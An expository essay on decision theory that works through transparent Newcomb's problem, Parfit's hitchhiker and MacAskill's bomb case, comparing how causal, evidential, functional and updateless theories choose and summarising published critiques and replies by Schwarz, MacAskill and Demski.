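The agent that pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing back in the world where it pays. In some other problems, a policy requires the agent to give something up after a good observation, but makes that observation far more likely. The standard example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees, before choosing, what the predictor did.

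In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can take both a clear box and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that the agent would take only that box, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39 per cent chose both boxes and 31 per cent chose one.

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor put the million in the second box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both are full. Yudkowsky and Soares, who credit this version to Gary Drescher, say the most common view is that a rational agent takes both.

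A policy has to cover both things the agent might see. In the table, the forecast is about what the agent does if it sees the million.

| On seeing the million | On seeing an empty box | Forecast right (99%) | Forecast wrong (1%) | Average by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
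| Take both | Take one | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

An agent that always takes both boxes can expect 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, because it nearly always finds the second box empty. An agent committed to leaving the $1,000 when it sees the million, but free to take it otherwise, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. MacDermott and colleagues point out that CDT and EDT agents would both accept such a commitment if they could make it beforehand. With these sums, the committed agent does better as long as the predictor is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time.

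### Once the million is in view

Without a commitment, a CDT agent that sees the million compares $1,001,000 for taking both boxes with $1,000,000 for taking one, and takes both, as it did when the second box was opaque. An EDT agent took only the second box when it was opaque, because doing so was evidence that the box held the million. Now that the agent can see the contents, its choice provides no further evidence about them, so it compares the same two sums as the CDT agent and also takes both. A competent predictor foresees this, so both agents nearly always find the second box empty.

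This gives an EDT agent a strange reason not to look. If it could put on a blindfold before the prediction, and the predictor took the blindfold into account, the agent would face the ordinary Newcomb problem, take one box and expect $990,000 instead of $11,000. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares consider this a flaw in EDT, because a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make it worse off. An agent with the best policy in the table would lose $10 on average by wearing the blindfold, because it could no longer take the $1,000 when it saw that the other box was empty.

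An FDT agent takes one box even while looking at the million. Like a UDT agent, it uses the observation only to identify which output it is choosing, here its output for the input "full". Yudkowsky and Soares let q be the probability that it would take both boxes on seeing an empty box. If its output for "full" is to take one box, it expects $990,000 + $10q, and if the output is to take both, it expects $10,010 + $990q. With q equal to one, these are the $990,010 and $11,000 in the table. Taking both has the lower expected payoff because, when the agent imagines doing so, it imagines a world in which it would probably be looking at an empty box.

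But the agent can already see that the box is full. Suppose a thousand agents have the best policy (the one-boxers) and a thousand always take both boxes (the two-boxers). About 990 of the one-boxers see the million and leave with it. Only about ten of the two-boxers see it, but each leaves with $1,001,000. Among agents who see a full box, the two-boxers are $1,000 richer, and a causal decision theorist can say that this is the comparison that matters. On this view, which Yudkowsky and Soares trace to Joyce, one-boxers are richer overall only because the predictor rewards irrationality.

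Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a problem can reward a bad way of choosing. A predictor might give money only to agents who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, but that wouldn't make alphabetical order a good way to choose. They reply that Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reasons. They add that calling one-boxers irrational assumes the point in dispute. This answers the charge of unfairness well, but a causal decision theorist can drop the charge and still say that an agent in front of a full box loses $1,000 by leaving the other one.

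Appealing to dominance doesn't settle the matter either, because each side's notion of dominance already assumes an answer to what would happen if the agent chose differently. One act dominates another if switching to it sometimes improves the outcome and never worsens it, with the rest of the world held constant. If the agent holds the predictor's forecast constant, taking both boxes dominates. If it holds the match between forecast and decision constant, as Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, switching from one box to two makes it worse off.

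### Following the arrows

MacDermott and colleagues use causal graphs to show where the theories differ. For the opaque version, the graph begins with three nodes: the agent's decision, the prediction and the payoff. Arrows run from the decision and the prediction to the payoff because both affect it. The decision and the prediction are correlated, but neither causes the other, so something else must explain the correlation.

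To supply the explanation, MacDermott and colleagues give each node a *mechanism*, a further node that determines how the first one behaves. The mechanism for the decision is the agent's decision rule, which is the same thing as its policy when there is only one decision to make. The mechanism for the prediction is the predictor's method, which depends on the agent's rule. The rule then affects the payoff by two routes:

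rule → decision → payoff

rule → predictor's method → prediction → payoff

An EDT agent conditions on its decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, and therefore about the prediction, which determines whether the million is there. Taking one box is thus evidence that the million is there. A CDT agent treats its decision as set from outside, which cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision. The decision then carries no information about the prediction and affects only the extra $1,000. An agent using an updateless theory sets or conditions on the rule itself, so it takes into account the rule's influence on both the prediction and the decision.

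Transparent boxes add an arrow from the prediction to the decision, since the agent sees what the predictor did before choosing. An updateful agent conditions on that observation. For EDT, this blocks the path from the decision back to the rule and then through the prediction to the million, leaving only the direct path from the decision to the payoff. An updateless agent doesn't condition on the prediction, so its rule still affects the payoff through both the prediction and the decision.

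The prisoner's dilemma against a twin with the same source code needs one more distinction. Setting the agent's rule could mean changing what this one copy of the code compiles into, which would leave the twin's rule as it was. Or it could mean changing what the code compiles into wherever anyone runs it, which would change the twin's rule too. CDT uses the first, physical reading, and FDT the second, logical one. MacDermott and colleagues arrive at these verdicts:

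| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

With transparent boxes, all three updateful theories lead to taking both boxes, and all three updateless theories lead to taking one. Updateless CDT leads to taking one box using only ordinary physical causation, so logical causation isn't needed. In the twin case, updating makes no difference because neither player observes anything before choosing.

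The theories also differ in what an agent must learn before using them. For EDT, it could watch similar agents face the problem and record what they saw, did and received. For CDT, it would need an experiment that assigned acts to agents at random, in a way the predictor couldn't foresee. For updateless CDT, the experiment would assign whole decision rules. FDT still has no such method, so MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It needs only observational data, and it seems to differ from FDT only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined, such as the smoking lesion.

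### Choosing a policy with the million in view

As with the virus, choosing a rule doesn't help an agent that has already conditioned on what it sees. Once the agent sees the million, it values a rule of taking both boxes at $1,001,000 and a rule of taking one at $1,000,000. MacDermott and colleagues remark that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions would act differently if it chose rules instead of individual actions.

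Now suppose a CDT agent leaves its observation out of the calculation but still chooses an act. The act doesn't causally affect the predictor's forecast, so the second box is full with some probability p whatever the agent does. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000p + $1,000, so the agent again takes both.

### What the predictor has to forecast

The wording of the predictor's rule matters more when the agent can see whether the second box is full before choosing. Some versions say only that the predictor fills the second box if it forecasts that the agent will take one box, without mentioning what the agent sees. That rule is clear enough for an agent that always makes the same choice. But an agent might take both boxes when the second is full and only one when it is empty. If the predictor forecasts that this agent will take one box, it fills the second,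 and the agent takes both. If it forecasts that the agent will take both, it leaves the second empty, and the agent takes one. Either forecast is wrong, so no predictor can be reliable about this agent.

The opposite policy, taking one box when the second is full and both when it is empty, causes a different problem. Either forecast would come true, and the description doesn't determine which one the predictor makes. We therefore can't calculate what this policy is worth under the vaguer wording, although it is the best policy in the first table.

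According to MacDermott and colleagues, Christopher Meacham bans policies like the first of these so that agents can't make the prediction false. They instead make the prediction depend on the agent's rule and never on the decision itself. A prediction that both depends on the decision and influences it would create a loop, which these graphs don't allow. A prediction of what the agent would do on seeing a full box depends only on the rule, so it has a definite answer for every policy, even if the agent never sees a full box.

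The predictor could instead forecast what the agent would do on seeing an *empty* box, and fill the box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000. The problem is still well defined, but the best policy is now to leave the $1,000 when the second box is empty and take both boxes when it is full. This policy is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990, while always taking both is still worth $11,000.

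Leaving the $1,000 is harder to accept in this version. In the usual version, an agent that leaves it beside a visible million still gets the million. Here, if the predictor makes a mistake, which happens one time in a hundred, the agent with the best policy finds an empty box, leaves the $1,000 beside it and gets nothing. Anyone who takes one box in the usual version because that policy is best according to the prior should, for the same reason, accept leaving the $1,000 here.

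Making the predictor infallible would remove that outcome but could leave EDT unable to compare the two acts. In the usual version, an agent that sees the million could then be certain that it will take one box. Taking both boxes would have probability zero, and an EDT agent can't condition on an event of probability zero. A small chance of error avoids this problem.

### The driver in the desert

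*Parfit's hitchhiker*, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same structure but gives the predictor an ordinary motive. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. The driver will take the agent into town only if the agent is going to pay $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver can't enforce payment but is extremely good at spotting lies. In the reference entry *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is Paul Ekman, who has spent his life studying facial expressions, and both he and the agent are purely selfish.

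Once in town, a CDT agent has no reason to pay, because refusing cannot undo the rescue. An EDT agent has no reason either, because it already knows it is in town and paying would give it no further evidence of that. Both agents can work this out while still in the desert, so neither can honestly say that it will pay, and the driver leaves them to die.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat death as a loss of $1,000,000 and assume that the driver is right 99 per cent of the time. On average, an agent that would pay loses 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, and one that would refuse loses 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Subtracting these losses from $1,001,000 gives $990,010 and $11,000, the figures for transparent boxes. Reaching town corresponds to seeing the million, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000.

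The link between the two decisions is also easier to understand here. The agent's disposition to pay or not determines both what it does in town and what it knows about itself in the desert, and its face involuntarily reveals that knowledge. The problem is worth taking seriously even if the driver is only moderately good at reading faces, since a modest improvement in the chance of survival is worth more than $1,000 to most people.

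According to the entry, an agent can pay without being updateless. Its example is an agent using *timeless decision theory*, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. Once in town, this agent reasons that it would have died in the desert if its procedure had output "refuse". This appears to conflict with the verdicts of MacDermott and colleagues, whose updateful FDT takes both transparent boxes, which corresponds to refusing to pay.

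In the formula of MacDermott and colleagues, the agent imagines a different decision while holding fixed what it has observed, so it is still in town. The timeless agent first accepts that it is in town, then imagines a different output and recalculates everything that depends on that output, including whether the driver picked it up. This makes it pay the driver. The same reasoning wouldn't make it pay in counterfactual mugging, because the coin doesn't depend on the agent's procedure. If the agent imagines refusing after tails, the coin still shows tails, and the agent is $100 better off.

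Many people would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that framing explains the difference, because people picture the money left in the box when they consider the first problem and dying in the desert when they consider the second. They also mention that the hitchhiker would be betraying someone who saved its life, and conclude that intuitions this sensitive to presentation deserve little trust. But a promise and a debt of gratitude are reasons to pay that don't depend on prediction. If they explain the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay, that intuition doesn't support taking one box, and the proper test is a hitchhiker who cares about neither promises nor gratitude.

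Parfit did not conclude from the case that a self-interested person should pay. In his version, the stranded traveller can't lie convincingly and never does what they believe will be worse for them. He considers the suggestion that the traveller could decide to keep the promise, since deciding to would save their life. He answers that the traveller knows paying will be worse for them once they are home, so they know they won't pay, and nobody can decide to do what they know they won't do. It would be rational for the traveller to become trustworthy, if they could, even though the later payment would still be irrational under the theory of self-interest. Parfit denied that this makes the theory fail in its own terms.

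### Who gets the benefit

A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay is left in the desert, while an agent that would refuse to pay Omega may lose only in a world where the coin landed the other way. The post *Two Types of Updatelessness* uses this difference to classify cases. In *all-upside* cases, the agent does better in its actual situation by choosing as its earlier self would have wanted. In *mixed-upside* cases, the gains go to possible selves that the agent no longer believes in, and whether the policy is worth adopting depends entirely on the prior. LessWrong's entry *Counterfactual Mugging* puts the mugging in the mixed-upside group and contrasts it with Newcomb's problem and Parfit's hitchhiker.

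A reader of the post objected that the gains go to other possible selves in both kinds of case, since an agent that leaves $1,000 beside a visible million gains nothing at that moment. The reader thought the real difference was that in the mugging, the agent exists in the tails world whatever it does, whereas in an all-upside case, a different choice could mean that its present situation never arose. The author agreed, but added that policies also differ in whether the change they make to the set of possible worlds is definitely an improvement or only a gamble.

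We can check this by comparing policies across circumstances they don't affect. In the mugging, a payer is $10,000 better off than a refuser if the coin lands heads and $100 worse off if it lands tails. In the two-sided version, where Omega asks for money whichever way the coin lands, the payer is $9,900 better off either way. With transparent boxes and an infallible predictor, the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,000, and the two-boxer doesn't do better in any circumstance.

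The distinction is less clear if the predictor is right only 99 per cent of the time. The best policy then earns $999,000 more than always taking both boxes when the prediction is right, but $1,000,000 less when it is wrong. Judged this way, the usual version of the problem is also a gamble, though a very favourable one.

The transparent-box problem still differs from the mugging, where seeing tails rules out heads whatever the agent would do. Seeing the million doesn't by itself tell the agent whether the forecast was right, because that depends on what it is about to do. If it takes one box, the forecast was right, and it is in the circumstance where its policy pays. A causal decision theorist will answer that the million is there in any case. But an agent that takes one box isn't giving up money to benefit a world that its observations have ruled out regardless of its policy.

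The post suggests that the two kinds of cases may need separate methods. All-upside cases might allow objective guarantees that the agent does well, while mixed-upside cases involve compromise because the result depends on the prior. Some decision theories already handle the all-upside cases without giving the updateless answer in the mugging.

A policy that makes a good observation more likely isn't always worth having. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein. An agent hears a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends a letter demanding $1,000, but only if either the rumour is false and the agent will pay, or the rumour is true and the agent will refuse.

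An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying means that there are no termites. But paying doesn't get rid of any termites. A policy of paying only affects when the letter arrives. A payer receives it only when the house has no termites, and then loses $1,000. If the prior probability of termites is p, a payer loses $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p) on average and a refuser loses $1,000,000p. An agent that chooses its policy using the prior refuses, as does an ordinary CDT agent.

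### If the agent might be the prediction

As in the mugging, an updateful agent can have a reason to give up money if it might be the predictor's simulation. An agent that sees a full second box could be inside the simulation, before the predictor has decided whether to fill the real one. Seeing the full box therefore doesn't rule out the world in which the real agent finds it empty.

This argument works even for a CDT agent, because a simulated choice causally determines whether the predictor fills the box. Suppose the simulation is accurate and the agent wants the real agent to have as much money as possible. If the agent is simulated, taking one box gets the real agent at least $999,000 more than taking both would. If it is real, taking one box costs it $1,000. Let s be the probability that it is simulated. Taking one box is better if 999,000s > 1,000(1 − s), which is true whenever s is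 greater than one in a thousand.

Stipulating that the agent knows it is real would rule this out, but it would also limit how the predictor can work. A real agent can't tell itself apart from a simulated one with exactly the same experiences and evidence, so the predictor has to forecast the choice without creating anything that could mistake itself for the agent.

The reply still fails when the predictor makes its forecast some other way, so it doesn't help the hitchhiker. The driver predicts by reading the hitchhiker's face in the desert, which needn't create anyone who experiences standing at a cash machine in town. An agent at the cash machine can therefore be confident that it is real and that the driver has already rescued it.

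## Choosing a box known to hold a bomb

A hitchhiker who pays the driver after the rescue is $1,000 poorer but alive. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill devised a case in which similar reasoning leads to the agent's death.

The agent faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box holds a live bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent's choice and put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that the agent would take the right one. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted "right" and therefore put the bomb in the left box. The agent is the only person left in the universe. It has a happy life, and will never meet anyone again or face another choice that someone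 has predicted.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100. An FDT agent takes the left box. It reasons that if its algorithm output "left", the simulation would have output "left" too, so there would be no bomb and the agent would save $100.

### What each policy costs

MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. A commenter under his post pointed out that if it saw an empty left box, the case creates no disagreement. Any agent would take an empty left box for free, so a bomb means that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent then pays $100 to avoid the bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by specifying that the predictor forecasts what the agent does when it sees the bomb.

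Let e be the predictor's error rate, whatever the agent's policy, and let V be the dollar value the agent puts on not burning to death.

| On seeing the bomb | On seeing no bomb | Average cost by the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Take left | Take left | eV |
| Take right | Take left | $100(1 − e) |
| Take right | Take right | $100 |
| Take left | Take right | $100(1 − e) + eV |

Always taking left is better than always taking right if V is less than 100/e. The limit on V is $100 lower when always taking left is compared with the slightly cheaper policy in the second row. At MacAskill's error rate, 100/e is a hundred trillion trillion dollars. An agent that values its life at $10 million would lose an average of one hundred-quadrillionth of a dollar by always taking left.

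The verdict depends on that very low error rate. If the predictor were wrong one time in a hundred, always taking left would cost the same agent $100,000 on average, so an updateless agent would pay the $100 to take right. It would take left only if the error rate were below about one in 100,000.

One commenter suspects that people misjudge the problem because of its extreme numbers. The commenter says most of us would refuse to press a button that paid $100 but carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, although we take far greater risks for less. The commenter suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and raising the predictor's error rate. An updateless agent then takes the left box if the predictor is wrong less than one time in eleven. This version is easier to think about, but the objection survives because the agent still accepts a guaranteed $1,000 fine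 to avoid paying $100.

### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill draws a principle from the case that he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. He holds that an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. An agent that takes the left box knowing it holds the bomb violates this principle. Some people will object that nobody should be certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill answers that an agent is certain of whatever is part of its evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for near-certainty.

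Critics treat the case as a refutation because the agent burns to death to uphold a policy that would have saved it $100 in worlds where the left box is empty, and it knows that none of those worlds is actual. Nobody else benefits, and there is no later occasion on which having kept to the policy could help.

Several commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids the hitchhiker to pay once safely in town. The principle likewise forbids taking a visible million and leaving the $1,000 beside it. Accepting the principle therefore means rejecting the updateless answer in both cases, so anyone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay already has a reason to doubt it.

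The cases differ in one respect, however. A hitchhiker who pays is alive because the driver correctly predicted that it would pay. An agent that takes the left box with a bomb in it is in the one situation where its policy has failed. It is more like an agent that leaves $1,000 behind and takes a box that is empty because the predictor made a mistake. One can think that the hitchhiker should pay because paying is correlated with being rescued, without thinking that anyone should take the bomb.

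### Replies that rely on the prior

Abram Demski, who had read a draft, replied that taking left is optimal under the probabilities that define the problem. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent disposed to take left will do better than one disposed to take right. He thought that objecting once the bomb is in sight is like losing an excellent bet and then complaining that it was irrational. Another commenter, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed.

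These comparisons explain why the policy is a good one to have, but they leave out the difficulty that the agent hasn't yet taken a box. The gambler can't withdraw the bet, and the passengers can't leave the plane. A closer comparison would be a passenger on a falling plane who has a parachute and is deciding whether to use it.

Demski also argues for judging the choice by the prior. He thinks every decision problem should come with a well-specified way of putting agents into it, which he calls its *construction*, and that we should evaluate agents by how well they deal with the construction. MacAskill's description starts with the bomb already in place, but it also gives an error rate, which implies that things could have gone otherwise. If he had said only that taking the left box means death and taking the right box costs $100, an FDT agent would regard it as a completely different problem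 and pay.

Demski adds that the verdict doesn't require strange suppositions about mathematics. If we draw the problem as a one-player game, a tree of moves and chance events, the strategy that does best from the start takes the left box. A CDT agent also requires each part of the strategy to be best from the point where it comes into play. Game theorists know both standards well, so the updateless verdict is at least coherent. But a critic can accept this analysis and still prefer the CDT agent's standard.

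### Replies that doubt the bomb

Other defenders question whether the agent should believe that it is about to burn. One commenter argued that "helpful" doesn't mean "honest", so the agent should ignore the note. Another replied that the scenario doesn't need the note, since the boxes could have glass windows. In MacAskill's version the boxes are already open, so the agent can see the bomb.

A more careful version of the doubt uses the error rate. Suppose an agent is sure that it takes left on seeing a bomb. It expects a real bomb only once in a trillion trillion times. If it has a one in a billion chance of hallucinating a bomb, a hallucination is a quadrillion times more likely than a real one. An ordinary agent that conditions on what it sees would then take left too. But the agent should also doubt the error rate it was told. If the predictor errs far more often than that, the bomb is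 probably real and the agent should pay for the right box. The commenter who raised this second doubt advised taking the right box.

The agent might also be the simulation, and how likely this is depends on which box it will take. If it takes left on seeing a bomb, the simulated agent sees one every time and the real agent almost never does, so an agent looking at a bomb is almost certainly simulated. If it takes right, both see a bomb, and the chance of being simulated is about one half, counting the two encounters equally. Suppose the agent cares about the real agent. If it expects to take right, it sees taking left as an even chance of saving the real agent $100 and an even chance of burning, so it takes right. If it expects to take left, it concludes that it is almost certainly simulated, so it takes left to save the real agent $100. Each expectation leads the agent to act as it expected,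 and the simulation argument gives it no reason to start with one rather than the other.

The argument for taking left also fails for an agent that cares only about what happens to itself. Such an agent may reason that if it is simulated, it will cease to exist whichever box it takes, and if it is real, taking left will kill it. One commenter observed that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this could be a problem in applying UDT to people, though not in designing an AI, which needn't have selfish values.

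None of these doubts answers MacAskill's objection on its own terms, because he stipulates that the agent is certain what its act will cause. Only the replies that rely on the prior imply that the agent should take left even with that certainty.

### Judging a theory by how its followers fare

Schwarz reached a verdict similar to MacAskill's with a case about blackmail. An agent can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the agent is certain never to be in such a situation again. An FDT agent refuses, because agents that refuse rarely receive such demands. Schwarz calls this insane, because the agent has already received the demand and can no longer avoid it.

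As with the virus, refusing is better, judged by the prior probabilities, only if the blackmailer is reliable enough. If ruin costs $1 million, the blackmailer must be wrong in fewer than about one in a million cases.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend FDT by saying that agents who follow it achieve more utility. Schwarz answers that this depends on which outcomes are counted. Among agents that have received the blackmailer's demand, those that pay do far better. If we also count how rarely refusers are blackmailed, FDT agents can do better overall. But an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime could get much the same result by building a vengeful CDT agent, which would rather ruin the blackmailer than protect its own secret. That agent would still take both boxes when they are transparent, but Schwarz thinks that situation practically never arises.

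Schwarz also imagines someone who punishes FDT agents by offering them worse options. A commenter replied that no decision theory can protect an agent from being punished for using it. In the same discussion, Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a better test is to compare results in a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them. CDT agents generally win by that test, but he admits he can't prove it is the better one.

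MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares shift between several measures of how well a decision theory does, including lifetime utility, the average over repeated trials and expected utility. They say, for example, that it would be good news to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. MacAskill replies that this depends on the world she lives in, because a parent who knew what long-dead predictors had put in her boxes would hope that she followed CDT.

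Demski said in comments on the draft that the intended measure is expected utility according to the problem's prior. MacAskill's counterexample is someone who used to think they preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found they prefer hummus. He says they should still choose avocado if judged by the prior. This objection fails because a policy can assign hummus to one result of the tasting and avocado to the other, and that policy does best by the prior. Nobody is predicting the choice of sandwich, so conditioning and choosing by the prior agree, as they did with the urn.

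Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, observe that any sensible decision theory is optimal by its own standard. They conclude that the best way to argue against a theory is to make its standard look foolish. Their example against EDT is a prisoner who pays to make a red warning light come on more often, so that seeing red is weaker evidence that he will be tortured, even though this doesn't change his chance of being tortured.

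MacAskill's bomb case is best understood as this kind of argument against choosing by the prior, but it is less decisive. The prisoner's payment achieves nothing in any world, whereas a policy of taking the left box saves $100 in nearly every world that was possible beforehand. The dispute is over whether that saving can justify burning to death once the policy has failed.

### Objections to the link

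Both critics also attack FDT's account of when two decisions are linked. The objection about burning doesn't depend on that account. An agent using updateless CDT, which relies only on physical causes, would presumably take the left box too, since its policy affects the simulation.

MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't run anything like the agent's algorithm. It might go by nationality, for example, if Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. An FDT agent would then take both boxes. Several defenders accept this result, on the grounds that an English agent can't make the predictor think it is Scottish and so may as well take the extra $1,000. MacAskill thinks this gives up much of the theory's original appeal, which came from taking one box, because the intuition for doing so never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

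He also doubts that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. The two machines compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". A commenter replied that an agent can use whichever interpretation matters to the payoff, just as it can match "two-box" with "deux boîtes". That works when the problem makes the relevant outputs obvious. Demski concedes that the general question is a big challenge for FDT, though he thinks we need an answer for other reasons too, such as to say which physical systems are conscious.

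A related objection is that a tiny change in a process could turn it from a mere cause of the agent's behaviour into a prediction of it, reversing what the agent should do. FDT's defenders reply that all maximisers switch abruptly, as when a traveller choosing between two hotels changes her mind because one price rises by a penny. But the hotels are then about equally good, whereas FDT's verdict could reverse with hundreds of thousands of dollars at stake if a process either counts as running the agent's algorithm or doesn't. Allowing the link between a process and the agent's algorithm to vary in strength would avoid this, but that requires a theory of how strong each link is.

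Schwarz's main technical objection is that anything follows from the supposition that FDT outputs something other than what it does output, because that supposition is mathematically false. One could derive from it that the second box would be empty, that it would hold a million and that it would contain a round square. Demski replied to MacAskill's version of this objection that CDT faces the same problem, because physics is mathematics. He later withdrew that argument after a commenter noted that one can ask, without supposing any false mathematics, what would happen if a physical system were suddenly in a different state.

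In Schwarz's *Procreation* case, the agent's decision is linked to his father's, and FDT doesn't update on the fact that he exists. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He values existing even if he is miserable, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so he follows FDT and has them. A CDT agent with the same father would remain childless and be happier. The comparison isn't quite between two families that each follow one theory, because the CDT agent benefits from a father who followed FDT. Still, the son already exists, and his decision can't change his father's. An updateful version of FDT would hold his existence fixed and let him stay childless.

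### One theory for acts and another for policies

Both sides may be right if we evaluate acts and dispositions separately. MacAskill proposes *global* causal decision theory, on which the right act, rule, character or anything else we might evaluate is the one that maximises expected utility. In a prisoner's dilemma, the right act may be to defect even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates. He says much the same about blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker. He rejects the phrase "rational irrationality" for such behaviour because the disposition is rational and the act is irrational, so no single thing is both. His view implies that before the bomb prediction it was best to be someone who would take left, but that the best act now is to take right.

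Cole Wyeth's post *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* further divides the subject into three. Action theory is about which act is best, and it treats the decision-maker as separate from the rest of the world. In policy theory, where Wyeth puts FDT, the environment may react to the agent's policy as well as to its acts. Agent theory is about which machine or program would be best to build. On this view, it is silly to ask whether CDT or EDT is better without saying which simplifying assumptions hold.

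This removes some of the confusion, but the agent can take only one box, and global CDT recommends paying $100 as the best act. Demski noticed that this conflicts with the result of applying the theory to the output of the agent's algorithm on seeing the bomb. The best output is "left", because the output also determines what the simulation does. Global CDT then recommends one box as an act and the other as an output, although producing the output and performing the act are the same event.

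Demski argues against the division at greater length in a later essay, *Coherent Care*. He calls an agent's beliefs, values and available acts at the moment of choice a *decision-point*. Demski thinks we should ask what happens when we put a decision procedure into a situation, whereas someone who thinks of decision theory as advice may regard the decision-point as the whole problem. He defines a decision problem as a process, possibly involving chance, that takes a procedure and produces a world. The process can query the procedure about what it would do at various decision-points, but can't read its code.

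This definition shows when a procedure doesn't fit a problem. In the smoking lesion case, a CDT agent that knows it follows CDT knows that it will smoke whether or not it has the lesion, so it can't believe that its smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though the statistics suggest it is. If the problem gives the agent that belief anyway, the agent's expectations won't match what happens when we run the problem. Demski calls such a problem miscalibrated for that agent, and thinks it's unfair to misinform an agent and then blame it for choosing badly.

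He gives two definitions of calibration. A problem is *observation-calibrated* for a procedure if, at each query, the agent's beliefs match the true probabilities given its observation, with that procedure in place. The condition doesn't apply to observations with probability zero. The transparent boxes problem is observation-calibrated, and by the same reasoning so is MacAskill's bomb problem. An agent that takes left will see a real bomb once in a trillion trillion times, and will then be right to think it is there. If the predictor were infallible, that agent would never see a real bomb, so the objection that it burns wouldn't apply.

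The other definition, *subjective-state calibration*, also counts queries that a predictor only imagines making. The agent's beliefs must be accurate across all the occasions when it has them, real or imagined. An agent that seems to see a bomb must therefore allow for the chance that a predictor is only imagining the situation. This gives conditioning agents the information they need to do well, much as the simulation argument does. Demski prefers the first definition because it seems to cover more problems, though he allows that he might come to see the two as equally general.

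He argues that if we accept observation calibration and judge procedures by their average performance, updateful and updateless theories become rival procedures for the same problems, and the updateless one scores higher. That follows, but it depends mainly on the second condition. Schwarz and MacAskill can agree that a problem should describe the agent's situation accurately and still deny that average performance determines which box to take when the agent can see the bomb.

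The demand for calibration is debatable. David Lewis, a founder of causal decision theory, held that the theory should also guide people who are only partly rational and don't fully know themselves. Demski replies that a designer wouldn't introduce such flaws on purpose. He admits that real agents are often badly mistaken about their circumstances, and would eventually like to replace calibration with guarantees about what an agent can learn.

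His other argument starts from the observation that the parts of an agent in nature mostly serve common purposes. A shark's skin helps it glide through the water, and a chinchilla's teeth suit the grass it eats. Good advice therefore shouldn't set one of an agent's decisions against another. One way to make this precise is to treat each decision-point as having its own preferences and look for a change of procedure that would make some decision-points better off and none worse off. If such a change exists, the agent is in conflict with itself.

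An agent that refuses Omega's request on both sides of the coin fails this test, since paying on both sides would leave it $9,900 richer whichever way the coin lands. In the bomb case, switching from the right box to the left helps the agent in worlds without a bomb but kills it in worlds with one, so an agent can take the right box and still pass the test.

Demski allows for something similar in counterfactual mugging. He sketches a theory in which an agent can be uncertain about which facts bear on what it cares about. If it cares only about the real world, how the coin landed is one of those facts, and it may refuse to pay. An agent that treated every fact this way would be fully updateful, while one with no such uncertainty would be fully updateless. He says he hasn't fully worked out the theory, but if it succeeds, an agent could take the right-hand box without being in conflict with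 itself, provided it doesn't care about worlds in which the left box is empty.

Demski also concedes a drawback of updateless choice. For each observation-calibrated problem, UDT defines a procedure that does best, but no single procedure does best in all of them. The decision point supplies only the agent's current beliefs, which already include the bomb. To work out that choosing the left box was a good policy, the agent must also know how likely a bomb was beforehand, and that prior has to come from outside the decision point. CDT and EDT agents can choose using only what the decision point contains, although CDT agents also need causal information.

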